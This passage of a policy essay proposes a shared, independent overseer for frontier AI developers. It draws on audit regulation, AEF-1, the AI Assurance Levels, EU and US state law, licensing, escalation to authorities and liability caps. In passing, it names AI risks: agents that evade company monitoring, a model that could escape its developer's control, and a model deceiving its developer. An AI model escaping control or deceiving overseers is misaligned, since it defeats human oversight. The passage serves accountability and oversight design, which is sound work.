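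The odds rule out luck, but either better audits or more lenient inspectors could explain the result. A rate of 8% is also less strange than the 2023 and 2024 figures make it look, since the Big Four's combined rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Inspectors still faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports, but brokerages' auditors are not the firms the author suspects of having influence.

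The suspicion is understandable given what has happened to the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's budget fell by 9% in a year, its staff by about 5%, and the fee that funds it by 18.4%, to $306 million. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB disciplined auditors 37 times in 2025, down from 51, and that its fines halved to about $17.6 million. It had completed most of those cases before its chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July. One large law firm has told auditors there has "never been a better time" to challenge the inspectors' findings.

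A supervisor of AI overseers could also let its standards slip, particularly under a government that wants its companies to win a race. Adding another supervisor above it would only create the same problem one level up. But the blogger could raise the alarm about the PCAOB because it has to publish its results for each firm every year. An AI supervisor should have the same duty from the beginning, so that people can see when its standards slip.

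### The evaluators' own standard

AI evaluators have so far written their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, released its standard AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation that calls itself independent, and ends with a checklist that the evaluator fills in. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun using it.

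On independence, AEF-1 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares in the developer or its competitors and any staff who work for either during the evaluation. Ties to competitors matter more for a shared overseer than for most evaluators, but AEF-1 only requires their disclosure. It does not expressly forbid OpenAI, for example, from controlling an organisation that evaluates Anthropic.

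Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with a fictional brother and sister who start an AI company. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves and sets up an evaluation business with money from their father, who has also invested in the AI company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. None of the checklist's specific questions would catch any of this, although an honest evaluator would surely mention it under the general duty to disclose conflicts. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard runs to about 19 pages, while medical journal editors need only one, and that it takes no account of the long-established research on conflicts of interest.

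For access and disclosure, the clearest statement of what the evaluators want is the open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published in September, which names AEF-1 as an example of the terms companies should accept. Evaluators inside a company should be able to:

- see the same systems, data and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders;
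- talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one;
- reach the company's board quickly and without anyone filtering what they say;
- publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, after a redaction process that has a time limit and covers only a few interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to this, apart from the exception for model architecture. OpenAI's terms for Apollo are further away, because Apollo's team can't speak freely to employees who are not on an approved list.

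A published checklist makes it easier to compare evaluators who answer it honestly. It does little to prevent dishonest answers, because nobody checks the answers or can punish false ones. Deloitte's review of Andersen, a fellow accounting firm, is a reason to doubt that evaluators could fill this gap by checking each other.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues address a different weakness, that two audits with the same name can differ greatly in depth. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor has seen and how much it has had to take on trust.

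| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best existing practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
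| AAL-3 | Few assumptions; all relevant systems and processes | The same with high confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty as well | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company states that it monitors all its AI agents. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitoring on one model that the company has set up for the purpose. At AAL-2, the auditor would also read internal records and interview staff to learn whether the monitoring runs in everyday use. At AAL-3, the auditor would look for agents anywhere in the company that the monitoring misses. The auditor could rule out a group of computers that the company had hidden only at AAL-4.

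METR's work at Anthropic this autumn looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, at least on the subjects METR studies. A full audit, as Brundage and colleagues intend it, would also cover misuse, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. A shared overseer could print the level on every report. Readers would then know that a two-week review of documents deserves less confidence than a three-month stay, and a company could not pass off one as the other.

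The levels only help if someone can tell an auditor that it has claimed too high a level. Brundage and colleagues propose giving this job to an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. They also want tiered accreditation with separate endorsements for specialities, so that an organisation such as SecureBio could qualify to assess only biological risks. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a major change to the model.

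Several of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have to submit to the new body. These authors' willingness to accept supervision is encouraging, although established evaluators could also benefit from rules that new ones find hard to meet. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for one institution to both accredit and fund evaluators, which would address the problem of developers choosing and paying their own.

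Staffing such a body would be hard, because the people who know enough to inspect METR mostly work at METR or somewhere like it. But much of an inspection doesn't require that knowledge. An experienced accountant could check whether the evaluators followed the method they described, disclosed their ties and recorded evidence against their conclusions. The inspector would need the evaluators' notes, which may be on the developer's computers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that contracts could include rules for storing notes or placing them in escrow, and warns that giving the developer too much control over notes and records could undermine the evaluation. A neutral third party would hold any notes in escrow, so neither the developer nor the overseer could quietly delete them.

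### What the law requires now

The strongest requirement for outside evaluation is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched publicly and found no qualified evaluator. Evaluators must have relevant expertise and secure systems, and must agree to protect confidential information, but they need no licence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these promises, and Meta refused to sign.

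The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that its AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Commission can also evaluate models itself or appoint outside experts to do so. Under draft rules from this spring, these evaluations could cover a model's weights and use every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). If the Commission appointed the same experts to examine several developers, those experts would be a shared overseer that no developer could choose, pay or dismiss.

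California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to involve any, but the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so it can enforce a promise of outside evaluation made there.

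New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require outside assessment either. An early version would have required a yearly independent audit, but legislators removed this before passing the bill, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act creates an office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report serious safety incidents.

The FRONTIER Act in Congress would go further, but Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that it still lacks truly independent verification and a requirement to record events as they happen. Amodei's November proposals for a federal law include outside testing of models, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. The bill Anthropic had been circulating privately was weaker, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its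 leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Whether evaluators should need a licence

Audit firms want stricter rules on who can do this work. Desai, who runs Schellman, points out that two developers could fulfil the same commitment under the White House Accord with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, and independent quality reviews of the assessors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from A-LIGN, another firm that sells assessments to technology companies, similarly argues that a credible market protects the public as well as protecting careful auditors from competitors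 who charge less for worse work.

Both firms would make money from such rules, since they already have accreditations that a small research group would need time and money to obtain. Their argument about price is still right, because a developer that only needs to complete an audit by 31 December has little reason to pay for a thorough one when a quick one also meets the requirement.

Cotra's objection that there is no settled standard to audit against applies to licences too. The PCAOB can fault an audit because accountants broadly agree on what counts as enough evidence that a company's sales figures are right. Without similar agreement about AI, a licence might go to firms that are good at paperwork, whose approval would make a model look safer than anyone knows it to be. Cotra recommends publishing the evidence instead, which would also let companies learn from safety work that their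 rivals find hard to share privately.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead bases its design on verifying or disproving developers' safety claims. This can work for narrow claims. For example, an evaluator doesn't need to settle how to measure a model's intentions before checking whether a company records all its agents' actions. The approach works less well for a claim that the risk of catastrophe is low.

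A licence could therefore regulate an overseer's conduct and leave the choice of methods open. To keep its licence, an overseer would have to have no other business with its clients, disclose its staff's ties, protect confidential information, preserve its notes and admit inspectors. None of these conditions depends on a settled science of AI risk. Outsiders could judge the methods by the evidence, but only if companies allowed enough of it to be published. METR could publish little of what it found most informative at Anthropic in November, so an inspector bound to secrecy would have to review the rest on the public's behalf.

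### When a company ignores a grave warning

Suppose an overseer finds strong evidence that a model could escape its developer's control, and the chief executive decides to release it anyway. The overseer's contract will probably allow it to tell the board, but may not allow it to tell anyone else. In that case, if the board does nothing, the danger stays secret.

Under Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, an auditor that discovers that a client has probably broken the law must inform management and the board's audit committee. If the matter is serious and management doesn't deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board, which then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, whether or not it resigns. Investors and the client can't sue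 the auditor over what the report says.

A shared overseer could adopt nearly the same procedure by contract:

1. Two senior people at the overseer sign a written warning to the safety officer and the chief executive, marked as grave and setting out the evidence.
2. If the company hasn't acted within 24 hours, the overseer takes the warning to the board's safety committee.
3. The board has one day to notify a public authority named in the contract and to send the overseer a copy.
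4. If no copy arrives, the overseer notifies the authority itself. If people are in immediate danger, it does this at the start.

The contract should define "grave" narrowly, perhaps as a substantial chance of mass deaths or of losing control of a model before the next scheduled review. An overseer that went to the authorities over every disagreement would soon have no clients, and officials would stop reading its warnings. Requiring two signatures guards against one person's false alarm, but it could also let a cautious manager block a sceptical evaluator, so any evaluator should be able to send the board a dissent.

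Choosing the authority is harder. The EU's AI Office is the natural choice for models on the European market. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from the public as well as developers, but its system is for incidents that have already happened. The White House's AI task force could receive warnings from the companies that signed the Accord, though no law gives it the power to stop a release. Congress would have to create that power for the last step to have much effect.

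The overseer should not tell the company's rivals that the company has ignored a warning, since this would reveal the company's release plans. The overseer can still warn the rivals about the fault itself.

Evaluators would also need protection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but only if they are a developer's employees, so it probably doesn't cover an evaluator who works for somebody else. The contract should state that sending a grave warning through these steps never breaches confidentiality. A duty to report would also help, as it does for the AI Act's authorised representative.

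### Who pays when the overseer is wrong

An overseer can be wrong by passing a dangerous model or by raising the alarm about a safe one. If a model harms people after the overseer passes it, the developer should remain liable to them, just as a company remains responsible when its data protection officer or compliance officer makes a mistake. The developer built the model, decided to release it and earns the profits. The overseer's approval should not give the developer a defence in court, or developers would shop for approvals to protect themselves from lawsuits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

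Making the overseer liable for the whole loss as well would achieve little. If an accident cost $10 billion, the $71 million that METR has raised would cover 0.7% of it. METR would go bankrupt, and its other clients would lose their overseer because of a mistake that didn't involve them. American judges have worried about liability on this scale since 1931, when Benjamin Cardozo refused to make accountants liable to everyone who relied on a careless audit, because that could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

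But an overseer that never has to pay for harm it causes has less reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for good-faith auditing, provided the auditor follows established best practice and there is no "liability gap" in which nobody pays for the harm. Germany's limits on auditors' liability offer a model for the amount. After the collapse of the payments company Wirecard, whose auditor had approved its accounts for years, Germany raised the limit on what a listed company's auditor owes for ordinary negligence to €16 million and removed the limit for gross negligence.

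A shared overseer could accept a similar cap for each client and insure itself up to that amount. The insurance would have to cover all the clients at once, because a flaw in the overseer's method could cause the same mistake at every company. With six clients and a cap of €16 million each, the overseer would need €96 million of cover. A non-profit could hardly afford the premiums, so the developers should pay them through the same independent fund that pays for the evaluations.

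If the overseer raises a false alarm in good faith, the developer should bear the cost of the delay. An overseer that could owe a developer for a lost month of sales would hesitate to warn anyone. The overseer should still pay for secrets it leaks through carelessness, since compensation is the developer's only protection once a rival knows them.

There is little "established best practice" yet for testing whether a model would deceive its developer, so a court would find it hard to decide whether an overseer had chosen a reasonable test. Until that changes, the cap should depend on conduct a court can judge, such as whether the overseer did the tests it reported, kept its notes and disclosed its conflicts of interest. An overseer that found a grave danger and told nobody would lose the cap.
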